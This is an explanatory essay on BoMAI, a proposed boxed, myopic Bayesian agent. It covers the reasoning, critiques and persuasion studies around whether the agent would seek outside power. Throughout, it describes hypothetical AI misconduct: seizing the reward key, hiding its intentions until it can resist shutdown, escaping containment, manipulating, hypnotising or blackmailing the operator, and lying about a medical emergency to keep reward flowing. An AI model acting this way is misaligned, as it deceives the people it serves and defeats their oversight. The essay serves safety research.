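# Boxed myopic Bayesian agents and the guarantee that they stop seeking outside power

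## The problem the proposal answers

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) is a mathematical design for a learning agent that could match a skilled person at tasks that fit inside a closed room, yet would have no use for power over the world outside. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* to answer an old worry that machines that learn from reward might seek such power. An operator sits in the room with the computer, reads the agent's text, replies and enters rewards. The agent chooses its text only to earn as much reward as it can before the door opens. Cohen and colleagues say the design is far beyond what any real computer could run. Their proof covers an ideal case, with the assumptions written out.

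### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an agent its task by scoring what it does. At every step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which for BoMAI is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is the rule that takes the history of actions, observations and rewards and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An episode is a fixed number of steps. As Cohen and colleagues describe the method, designers build a reward signal that expresses their satisfaction, build an algorithm that learns to maximise it, and make sure that doing the task earns more reward than anything else could. If doing the task does earn the most reward, the same algorithm could draft a screenplay or propose an agenda for cancer research, depending only on what its operator rewards.

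To plan, the agent also needs to predict what its actions will lead to. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given any history and any next action. Only these predictions matter, so a world-model need not contain anything a person would recognise as a picture of the world.

An agent that is unsure which world-model is right can consider many at once. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior weight for each. After every observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that world-model assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The new weights are the posterior.

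Suppose the agent has two world-models of its operator. In the first, a polite answer earns a reward of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. In the second, the operator tosses a coin to decide the reward. The agent starts with a weight of 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second. It answers politely and gets a reward of 1. It then multiplies each weight by the probability that world-model gave to the reward, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.58, gives posterior weights of 0.31 and 0.69. A second reward raises the first world-model's weight to 0.45 and a third raises it to 0.59, so after three rewarded answers the first world-model has the larger weight.

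If the two world-models had given the same probabilities to everything the agent saw, the ratio between their weights would have stayed at one to four. Evidence changes the relative weights of hypotheses only when their predictions differ, and much of the trouble with reward comes from hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far.

### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

Someone still has to decide which world-models go on the list and how much prior weight each one gets. The classical answer relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite set of internal states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table of rules fixes what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Every known mechanical calculation can be done by some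 Turing machine. A universal Turing machine reads a program from its tape and imitates whatever machine the program describes.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and giving a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This quantifies Occam's razor, since each extra bit halves the weight. A program ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.

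Marcus Hutter, one of BoMAI's three authors, combined Solomonoff's prior with a planner to create AIXI. AIXI keeps every program that has reproduced its observations so far and gives shorter ones more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under that weighted mixture, assuming it will also choose the best action at each later step. Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Everitt, Lea and Hutter observe in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that AIXI is the most intelligent agent by that definition.

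No computer can run AIXI, however much memory and time it has. Calculating the weight of a possible next observation requires knowing which programs would print it, and some programs run forever without printing anything further. No general procedure can tell these from programs that are merely slow (this is the halting problem, which also goes back to Turing). A real machine could raise its estimate of the total weight by running more programs for longer, but there is no general way to work out how much weight is still missing. Ring and Orseau argued in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) that such agents are still worth studying, because only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the best strategy, and that guarantee helps in reasoning about the limits of computable ones.

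### From reward to power

One of AIXI's hypotheses is "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer", as *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) puts it. The hypothesis is true, so the evidence will probably come to favour it. An agent that plans with it can get reward by doing the task and relying on the operator to press the right key, or by taking control of the key. If some course of action leads to lasting control, AIXI will find it and take it, because control gives the maximum reward at every later step. The recipe's last condition, that nothing should yield more reward than the task, then fails. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter regard hijacking the reward as correct behaviour for an agent built to maximise it, not as a malfunction.

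Ring and Orseau had worked through a simplified version of the problem. They gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them. The reward maximiser uses the box to set its reward to 1 and keep it there, and it need not be certain that the box exists to do so. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the reward it expects without using it. If the maximum reward is 1, using the box has an expected reward of at least p, and ignoring it has one of at most 1 − p(1 − r), so the agent switches to the box no later than when p passes 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects half the maximum reward without the box therefore switches by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

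Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the optimal reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive with its code intact, because its reward is secure unless it loses its program. They presented these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and gave proofs where they could.

People could stop the agent by switching it off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an agent that expected to be shut down if caught tampering with its reward would do better to wait, hide its intentions and first gather enough power to hold off interference. Until then it might work diligently for the ordinary reward as cover, so its good conduct would be poor evidence that it had no such plan.

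A clearer reward signal does not obviously help. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that people send a reward to inform the agent that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent may instead conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute this conclusion, for the same reason that the ratio of one to four never changed in the example above. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' conclusion that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for energy, including the energy they need to grow food.

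The claim that an agent would seek control over its reward signal is one instance of a broader claim. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so capable agents with very different ends would converge on them. "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence", the paper that introduces BoMAI, calls this the Instrumental Convergence Thesis and summarizes it as saying that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, meaning "a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals".

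There is dispute over how much the general thesis establishes. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions in a standard model of reinforcement learning, optimal policies tend to keep the agent's options open, particularly where someone can shut the agent down. But it notes that this does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad have both found the arguments for convergence on power inadequate. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalises the thesis and finds some truth in it, but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing its final goals. He thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

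Little of this applies to AIXI, because its final goal is known and the value of controlling the key follows directly from that goal. The argument still requires that control be achievable and that the agent plan far enough ahead to benefit from it. BoMAI's design uses a door to target the second requirement.

### An exception to the rule

The intuition is that BoMAI cannot gain reward by changing the outside world. It chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode, and it cannot affect anything outside the room until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then it has received all the reward that the episode will bring. AIXI, by contrast, gains from seizing the keyboard because it continues to receive reward afterwards.

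The authors call an agent unambitious when it has no use for influence outside the room. Whether it has such a use depends on its own world-model. The four steps describe the room as it is, but BoMAI has to learn about the room from data, and a false world-model may fit all the data it has. The safety claim is therefore about the long run. Under the authors' assumptions, and with a probability as near to 1 as the designers like, there is an episode after which the agent always plans with a world-model in which outside power is useless.

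The second claim is that the agent is useful. Safety alone would be easy to achieve, since a machine that does nothing is also unambitious. In exploratory episodes, a human mentor chooses the agent's actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability that it hands an episode to the mentor falls to zero. They also expect, but do not prove, that it will do vastly better than any human, because people extract only a fraction of what their observations could teach them.

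Cohen's later work still treats long-term planning as central to the problem. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that the incentive to deceive people and thwart their control extends from reinforcement learners to long-term planning agents in general, and they propose that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable ones. Myopia, the restriction to the current episode, is one way to keep an agent out of that class. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) include it in a list of approaches about which they have serious concerns.

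### From "benign" to "unambitious"

Cohen first presented the idea on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, in early 2019. He was not yet comfortable publishing the paper where others could cite it, so in the post now titled *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* he offered cash prizes for criticism, totalling at least $15 per comment or $365, whichever was less. The eight prizes came to $365, and the largest went to Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, both long-standing writers on AI alignment.

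At the time, the paper called the agent "benign", and Dai won one of his prizes for objecting to the word. He pointed out that the new meaning matched neither ordinary usage nor any earlier technical definition. Although the agent has no use for the outside world, Dai noted that in the limit it would hack the operator's mind for maximum reward if it could. Cohen replied that he meant only that the agent had no goals outside the room, and that the intuition behind the word was "not existentially dangerous". Dai thought even this claimed too much, because the operator eventually leaves the room, and an idea the agent planted to get reward could then spread, even though the agent never aimed to spread it.

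A reply in the thread suggested "unambitious", and Cohen adopted it. He explained that he still suspected the agent would be benign for its whole lifetime, but he had formally shown only that it was unambitious in the limit, which is why the name includes "asymptotically". The new name is more accurate because it doesn't imply a guarantee about what happens to the operator.

The design changed more than the name did. In the version that the three authors posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2019, the prior penalised slow world-models, and the departing operator had to take, with some fixed probability, a drug that causes amnesia. Christiano's criticism had already forced one repair to that prior. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020), the version that appeared at the AAAI conference, replaced it with a prior that penalises memory.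 The paper also dropped the drug and two of the old assumptions. Its argument for safety depends on a new assumption, the Space Requirements Assumption, which the authors also examined experimentally. Their longer 2021 paper, in an IEEE journal on information theory, extends the conference version and adds variants of the agent for other uses.

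## The sealed room and the person inside it

The operator starts an episode from inside the room, and the door locks. At each step, BoMAI prints a text of limited length on a screen. The operator reads it, types a reply that is also limited in length, and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The printed text is the agent's action, and the typed reply is its observation. The episode has a time limit.

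The operator can leave early by pressing a button. Before the door opens, the computer finishes the episode by filling every remaining step with an empty reply and a reward of 0. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator presses the button after the fourth. The agent then receives six zeros, so its total can be at most 4 instead of 10. Nothing that happens after the door opens can add to the total.

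Cohen and colleagues run the agent on a computer with no outside connection and a formally verified operating system, one mathematically proven to do what its designers specified. They say that the operator in the room is "not a safety measure". The operator is there because nobody knows how to write a program that scores how good an argument is or how promising a research agenda is. Where a program can do the scoring, it could replace the operator. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen imagined a machine that reads the agent's text as a sequence of amino acids, makes the protein, measures how it behaves and returns a reward. He admitted that such a machine would require re-examining how well the room isolates the agent.

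### Why outside events cannot change the reward

Cohen and colleagues draw the setup as a causal diagram, with a node for each event or state and an arrow for each direct influence. In the diagram, the room and the outside world can affect each other only between episodes, when the operator can leave and come back.

Outside power is useless to the agent because it cannot change the current episode's rewards. To do so, an action in the episode would have to affect some outside event, which would then have to affect one of those rewards. The diagram would show this as a chain of arrows from the action out of the room to the event, and from there back to the reward. No such chain exists, because every arrow out of the room starts after the episode has ended. By then the agent already has all its rewards for the episode, including any zeros for unused steps, and a later event cannot change them.

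The argument that BoMAI won't seek outside power depends on both a sealed room and a short horizon. BoMAI could persuade the operator to bribe whoever takes the next shift to give full marks. This might raise the next episode's rewards, but BoMAI would gain nothing by proposing it, because it maximizes only the current episode's rewards. An agent that looked further ahead would find the bribe useful even in a perfectly sealed room. If the room had an internet connection, even a myopic agent could try to recruit someone to interfere before the episode ended.

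Influence from the outside world on the room does no harm. The operator brings in knowledge, moods and instructions, and the authors expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that an outside world exists without ever observing it directly. But the agent's actions during the episode cannot affect what the operator brought in. Even a radio playing the news in the room would give the agent no reason to meddle outside, since nothing it did during the episode could change the broadcast.

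This applies to the reward as the operator enters it. The number is then stored in a computer's memory, where someone might later alter it, and the agent's prior has to account for that possibility.

### Building the room

The argument fails if information has another way out, so an appendix to the 2021 paper describes a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals. Each layer has an airtight door. The computer sits in the inner wall of the first concrete box, where the operator can read the screen through the glass but cannot reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that cross the glass box, one of which serves as the door button.

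Pressure sensors monitor both near-vacuums. If the pressure rises in either, as it would if someone broke the glass, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, including the operator. Cohen and colleagues put the operator's occupational risk well below that of a coal miner or an astronaut. Blocking the door beam disarms the explosives, fills the near-vacuums with air and unlocks the doors.

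Most of this apparatus is there to contain the operator. BoMAI can act on the outside world only through the person who reads its text, so the walls have to hold even if that person is already working for the agent.

The design depends on three physical assumptions:

- Information can cross space only through waves in matter, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only a body and clothes.
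- The operator cannot control the emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

The authors argue from these that a builder could keep the information leaving the room in one episode below a chosen number of bits. They do not claim to reduce it to zero.

Vibration is the hardest channel for the authors to block. Unless the apparatus is in orbit, something solid has to hold up the glass box, and an operator could send a signal by tapping on it. A signal of very low frequency is too slow to carry much before the episode ends, and a human body cannot supply the energy for a very high one, so only a limited band of frequencies needs blocking. One part of the support would damp vibrations in that band, and another would add random noise to mask whatever remained. The authors sketch a damping method but do not try to solve the engineering. They also consider neutrinos, because the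 operator's body stops very slightly more of them than air does, and a sensitive enough detector outside could in theory follow the operator's movements. They set this aside because a person stops only about one neutrino every few years.

### Does the room have to hold?

Cohen had posted an earlier version of the design on the forum, where a commenter objected that an agent that understood physics better than people do might find a channel missing from the list. Cohen first answered that if anyone discovered such a channel, the builders would shut the agent down or change the room, and that until then nobody outside could pick up the signal. The commenter replied that an unknown channel might affect the outside world without anyone picking up a signal, by pushing matter around directly or feeding into a known channel. Cohen agreed that his answer had been hasty.

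The commenter added that a proof of physical impossibility holds only under some model of physics. Cohen agreed, but thought it extremely likely that no other channel exists for a person or a computer with a limited supply of energy. That estimate is sensible, but it means the mathematical guarantee depends on a guess about undiscovered physics.

Everitt and colleagues are more doubtful about boxes in general, writing that it may be infeasible to keep a highly intelligent system from breaking out, though boxing may still help with more limited ones. Cohen suspected that many intuitions about boxes come from a role-playing game in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) notes that the AI player won surprisingly often. Cohen answered that the AI in the game is not really in a box, because it talks to someone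 outside. BoMAI's conversation partner is in the room with it, and if BoMAI persuades that person to open the door, the episode ends and the rewards stop.

The same commenter then questioned whether the box matters. The box doesn't have to be secure if the agent doesn't want to get out, and an agent that can't get out doesn't have to be safe, though it won't be very useful either. The commenter argued that BoMAI is safe because the operator can be manipulated. A powerful agent will find some way to manipulate the operator into giving full reward, and it has no reason to break out as long as breaking out is harder. The commenter called this a "safety valve" and concluded that making the operator harder to manipulate would make the agent more useful but would also make escape more attractive by comparison.

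Cohen replied that if this were right, the setup would not be safe. An agent that maximises expected reward will take any improvement, however small. If manipulating the operator has an expected reward of 9.98 out of 10 and exploiting a hole in the wall has 9.99, the agent will exploit the hole. The commenter had allowed for this exception. In Cohen's view, the agent has no use for the outside world if and only if the box is secure.

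Cohen's argument is stronger, because the commenter treats "does not want to get out" as a trait the agent would have anywhere. BoMAI lacks a reason to leave only because of the walls and because its rewards are zero once the door opens. Still, "only if" is slightly too strong, since a leak helps the agent only if its effects can reach the reward before the episode ends. If the operator taps a message through the floor to an accomplice who needs a week to act, and the episode lasts an hour, the agent gains nothing. The walls have to prevent leaks from affecting the reward within the same episode, and a low enough limit on the number of escaping bits may be sufficient.

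### Convincing answers and correct ones

Even if the box is perfect, the operator still walks out of it. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* discusses AIs that people confine to answering questions and points out that such a system can still affect the world through its answers. People would build BoMAI for its answers, and the operator decides how much reward it gets for them.

Cohen and colleagues say that the agent has an incentive to give a convincing solution. The reward favours correct solutions only as far as the operator can recognise them. Paul Christiano won one of Cohen's prizes for distinguishing answers that look good to a person from answers that are good. He thought this difference would make the system uncompetitive, because someone who relied on the system in a complicated world, among people with less restricted AI advisers, would quickly fall behind.

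Wei Dai showed that the door gives BoMAI a reason to answer some questions falsely. Suppose the operator describes symptoms that need emergency treatment and asks whether they do. If BoMAI says yes, the operator leaves and the agent gets 0 for the rest of the episode, so it says no. In an episode of ten steps, with the question answered at the third, an honest yes earns at most 1, followed by seven zeros. A false no keeps the operator in the room for all eight remaining rewards, which total 4 even if the operator gives only 0.5 each time.

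Dai used the example to challenge the paper's statement that even an omniscient BoMAI would go on accomplishing "whatever task we wanted". Cohen admitted that this was a bit sloppy. The task has to be one that the operator can turn into a reward without leaving the room, such as "give an answer that sounds plausible to the operator" but not "give the true answer to a difficult question". Cohen and colleagues still kept the statement in the conference paper, but it is gone from the introduction of the 2021 version.

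As a partial fix, Dai also suggested having the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode, so that the agent would gain nothing by keeping anyone in the room. Cohen agreed that this was possible. In the medical case, the answers "yes" and "no" could then each earn at most 1. But the operator would still enter the reward before seeing a doctor, so the agent would give whichever answer sounded better.

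Cohen and his coauthors generally reply that such failures are not dangerous, so the designers "can tinker until it works", as they do with today's systems. Suppose BoMAI's solution to a problem persuades everyone but later turns out to be faulty. The operators now understand the problem better. They ask for a new proposal, and in the next episode they ask for the best argument that it will fail. If BoMAI convinces them, they are better prepared for the next proposal. On the forum, Cohen gave the example of a cancer researcher who tests a proposal, finds it worthless and returns having learned something.

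Dai doubted that the second question helps much. The argument against the proposal is also a text written to sound good, so the operators need another episode to check it, and another to check that check. They would be searching an exponentially growing tree of arguments and counterarguments by hand. Cohen agreed that the tree was exponential, but he expected operators to get better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning. Correct reasoning would then eventually become the agent's easiest way to convince them.

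### Manipulation, side effects and blackmail

An agent that seeks the operator's approval may find better ways to get it than argument. One commenter predicted that BoMAI, once powerful enough, would never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be hard compared with most tasks. Dai disagreed. If the episodes allowed enough exchanges and long enough answers, he put the chance above 0.9 that the best way to earn reward would be hypnosis or something similar, such as persuading the operator to adopt a worldview that called for generosity towards the AI.

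Cohen again proposed tinkering, this time by dividing the room in two and putting a second person in the other half to watch the operator for signs of hypnosis. The monitor's only power would be to end the episode. If that failed, the builders could try something else.

Dai's deeper worry was still that an idea the agent planted in the operator to earn reward might spread once the operator left the room. He had in mind bad but extremely persuasive ideas that would keep humanity from ever working out certain moral and philosophical questions correctly, rather than an operator who sets out to conquer the world.

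Cohen compared the worry that a very intelligent agent might cause unprecedented states of mind to the fear that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He said it was right to wonder about both. He could not rule out harmful side effects, because side effects on the world are the only reason to build the agent. But he thought catastrophe was unlikely unless an agent was steering towards it. A devoted follower of BoMAI would still be an ordinary person, and the agent would have no reason to teach that person how to gain power.

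Dai thought that tinkering could raise the risk. If there are many ways to manipulate an operator and a few would be catastrophic, designers who abandon the design after the first manipulation face that risk once, while designers who block each method as it appears and try again face it every time. With a 1% chance that any new method is catastrophic, twenty failures carry about an 18% risk of catastrophe. Cohen said this did not seem right to him and repeated that nothing pushes the agent towards the catastrophic methods. That is a reason to lower the 1% estimate, but repeated attempts still multiply the risk. Trial and error is safe only if the worst single failure is tolerable, which was the point in dispute.

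The 2021 paper also raises a "more serious" concern, that BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. It would have no incentive to withdraw the threat afterwards, because it does not care what happens outside. But Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent can carry out a threat only through the operator, "knowingly or unknowingly", once the operator has left. The operator can therefore defeat the threat by doing nothing outside, which makes it hard for the agent to issue a credible one. The paper adds that an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat available.

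The first reply works well against a threat that needs the operator's cooperation, but less well against one that uses the operator without their knowledge. An operator who does not know which of their actions would do the damage can be sure of avoiding it only by doing nothing, not even telling colleagues what the agent said.

### Two variants that aim at the truth

Cohen and colleagues describe two variants of BoMAI that should give correct answers more often. They offer no theorem for either.

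The first puts two agents in the room. It borrows from "AI Safety via Debate", a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, in which two AIs argue before a human judge about a yes-or-no question. One earns its reward if the judge decides yes and the other if the judge decides no. The hope is that false but convincing arguments are harder to find when an intelligent opponent is looking for flaws. But either debater would gain from taking over the world outside and settling the debate by force. So both debaters and the judge go in the sealed room, and both debaters lose if the door opens before the debate ends. In Dai's medical case, one of the two agents would now earn its reward only by convincing the operator that the symptoms are an emergency.

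Dai asked what the judge should do if one debater claims that the other is manipulating the judge and that reading further is dangerous. Cohen suggested that the judge stop reading the accused debater's text and pick the winner at random, giving the accuser a 25% chance. Dai replied that this would reward manipulation, because a debater caught manipulating the judge would still win 75% of the time. Cohen then appealed to the assumption behind debate that exposing a deception is easier than carrying one out. Dai could not find an argument for this assumption in the debate paper. He compared the judge to a computer with a security flaw, which stays vulnerable however well someone explains the attack, and Cohen had little to add.

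The second variant has no reward. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a credence, meaning a probability that it will happen. A log records which events later happen. The agent aims to make the operator's credence accurate. The score is the logarithm of the credence if the event happens, and the logarithm of 1 minus the credence if it does not.

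Suppose the agent gives an event a probability of 0.8. If the operator leaves with a credence of 0.5, the agent's expected score is −0.69 (in natural logarithms). A credence of 0.8 raises it to −0.50, but a credence of 0.99 lowers it to −0.93, because the penalty is large if the event doesn't happen. The agent does best when the operator's credence matches its own, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

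The agent might still try to rig the log by making the predicted events happen. To prevent this, the designers have it predict the log as a sequence that its own actions cannot affect, so it never considers rigging it. The box is still necessary because, without it, the agent would have a reason to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

This was Cohen's original idea, and he recalled some of its problems on the forum. An agent asked how to cure cancer might reply that the operator has bigger gaps in economics, since learning economics would improve more predictions. Cohen thought that choosing the events to suit the question might keep the agent on the subject. The scoring is also limited because it depends only on the number the operator enters, not the reasons behind it, so a false story that produced an accurate credence would score as well as a true one.

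### Evidence from experiments on persuasion

Cohen and Dai relied on intuition when they argued about manipulation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some measurements. Its four experiments compared how well AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and human persuaders could persuade a total of 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people on average, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

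| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

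These conditions resemble those in BoMAI's room, where a person with time to read exchanges text with a machine on a set topic. The systems in the experiments followed a general instruction to persuade with information. BoMAI would choose every word to raise its reward from one operator, so if anything the figures understate what it could do.

One result supports Dai's suggested precaution of limiting the number and length of the agent's answers. The AI systems normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held them to roughly the debaters' length and speed, about 55 words every 92 seconds, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters. They still moved opinion about as far as those debaters did, so the limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

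A second study looks more reassuring at first. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they randomly divided the voters into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The control group received neither kind of persuasion.

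The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If the question had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have shifted about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21. The covert campaign was weak partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered it. But even those who did hear the argument moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

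The operator comes to BoMAI with a question and stays to discuss the answer, so BoMAI would not have to wait for an opening. That makes the open conversation the better comparison. The covert result is more relevant to ideas slipped in alongside the main subject, where it is some evidence against Dai's fear.

People who had the open conversation noticed the persuasion, rating the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" than those who had a neutral chat, but it still changed their minds. Knowing BoMAI's goal therefore doesn't make an operator safe from it. Cohen's monitor may be more useful, since it only has to recognise manipulation and end the episode.

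Most of what an operator comes to believe in a single session might fade within months of leaving the room. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people who had talked to an AI about the charity no longer gave detectably more. But neither study measured whether people passed their new opinions on to others, who could keep believing them after the first person had stopped.

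Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the conversations. Their most important finding for the plan to tinker is that the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Operators who cannot tell from the conversation that BoMAI has misled them will find out only when something outside the room contradicts it. A cancer researcher can get such evidence from a laboratory within months, but no laboratory can test the moral and philosophical ideas that worried Dai.

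## How the agent learns, plans and asks a mentor for help

BoMAI starts without any data about its operator, so it has to learn which texts earn a reward. Cohen and colleagues give it a procedure that it runs once per episode:

1. It updates its posterior over world-models with everything it saw in the previous episode.
2. It calculates its expected information gain, which is how much it expects to learn if the mentor chooses the actions in the coming episode.
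3. It hands the episode to the mentor with probability min(1, η × expected information gain). The designers choose η (eta), a positive constant, and a larger η makes the agent ask for help more often.
4. If the mentor gets the episode, the mentor chooses every action in it. Otherwise the agent takes its most probable world-model, works out which policy would earn the most reward in this episode if that world-model were true, and follows that policy to the end.

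In reinforcement learning, an agent explores when it acts to learn and exploits when it acts to earn reward. BoMAI does one or the other for a whole episode.

The agent updates the weights of its world-models after every episode, whether it or the mentor chose the actions, because a world-model only predicts what follows an action. It also keeps a separate prior and posterior over hypotheses about the mentor's policy. It updates this posterior only after episodes in which the mentor acted, because its own actions are not evidence of what the mentor would do.

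The policy in step 4 covers every reply the operator might type, so the agent never needs to replan partway through the episode. Checking every possible policy to find the best one is infeasible. With a hundred possible texts per step, a ten-step episode allows 10²⁰ sequences of texts, before counting the operator's replies. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen said that a practical version would use something like Monte Carlo tree search, which samples the more promising sequences. Researchers would then have to check that this substitute had not made the agent unsafe.

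### Information gain

An observation is informative if it changes the agent's beliefs a lot. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this idea to decide when an earlier agent, called Inq, should explore, and BoMAI's rule is based on theirs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones. For a single outcome, it is a sum over all the hypotheses:

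gain = Σ new weight × ln(new weight ÷ old weight)

For BoMAI, each hypothesis in the sum pairs a world-model with a policy that the mentor might be following. The gain is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is zero if no weight changes and positive otherwise.

The agent does not know in advance how the mentor's episode will go, so it averages the information gain over every possible episode, weighting each by its probability under the agent's current beliefs. This average, the expected information gain, equals what the agent expects to learn about the world plus what it expects to learn about the mentor. An agent that already understood the operator perfectly would therefore still call in a mentor whose choices it could not predict.

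In an example where episodes last one step and η is 1, the agent can give a long or short answer. It has two world-models with a weight of 0.5 each. In both, a short answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise earns 0. A long answer earns 1 with probability 0.9 in the first world-model and 0.1 in the second. The agent knows that the mentor always gives long answers.

If the mentor acts, a reward of 1 would move the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, and a reward of 0 would move them to 0.1 and 0.9. In both cases the gain is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.368 nats, so the agent hands over the episode with probability 0.368.

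The two world-models are tied for most probable, and BoMAI may break ties in any way. If it picks the second, it gives a short answer whenever it acts for itself, because it expects 0.6 from a short answer and only 0.1 from a long one. It learns nothing from the result, since both world-models made the same prediction. Left to itself, it would give short answers forever, even if long ones were much better. The rule has to force it to explore, because a myopic agent gains nothing from knowledge that is useful only in later episodes and so would not choose to experiment.

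While the weights stay equal, each episode has a 0.368 chance of going to the mentor, so the first mentor episode comes after about three episodes on average. Suppose the mentor then gives a long answer that earns a reward of 1. The weights move to 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent starts giving long answers itself. It now assigns probability 0.82 to another reward of 1, which would bring a gain of 0.066, and probability 0.18 to a reward of 0, which would bring a gain of 0.511. The expected gain is about 0.146, so the chance of asking for help drops to 14.6%.

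A second reward of 1 lowers that chance to about 2%, whether the mentor or the agent gave the answer. A reward of 0 instead returns the weights to 0.5 each and the chance to 36.8%.

### Why a person does the exploring

Inq explores by itself. It considers "expeditions" of every length, each chosen to be as informative as possible, and the more it expects to learn from one, the more likely it is to follow it. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in any computable environment, Inq eventually does as well as the best possible policy could from the same position, provided it does not become ever more farsighted. BoMAI has a weaker guarantee, which is only that it will match a person.

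The stronger guarantee, that an agent is sure to become optimal in every computable environment, requires the agent to keep trying everything, which is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or such an agent reaches a point after which it never again has a real chance of causing it. The proof assumes that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

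If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The authors call the second outcome incapacitation, because it takes away much of what an advanced agent could otherwise do. They compare it to a psychiatric hospital, where even a pen could give a patient the means to die. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake.

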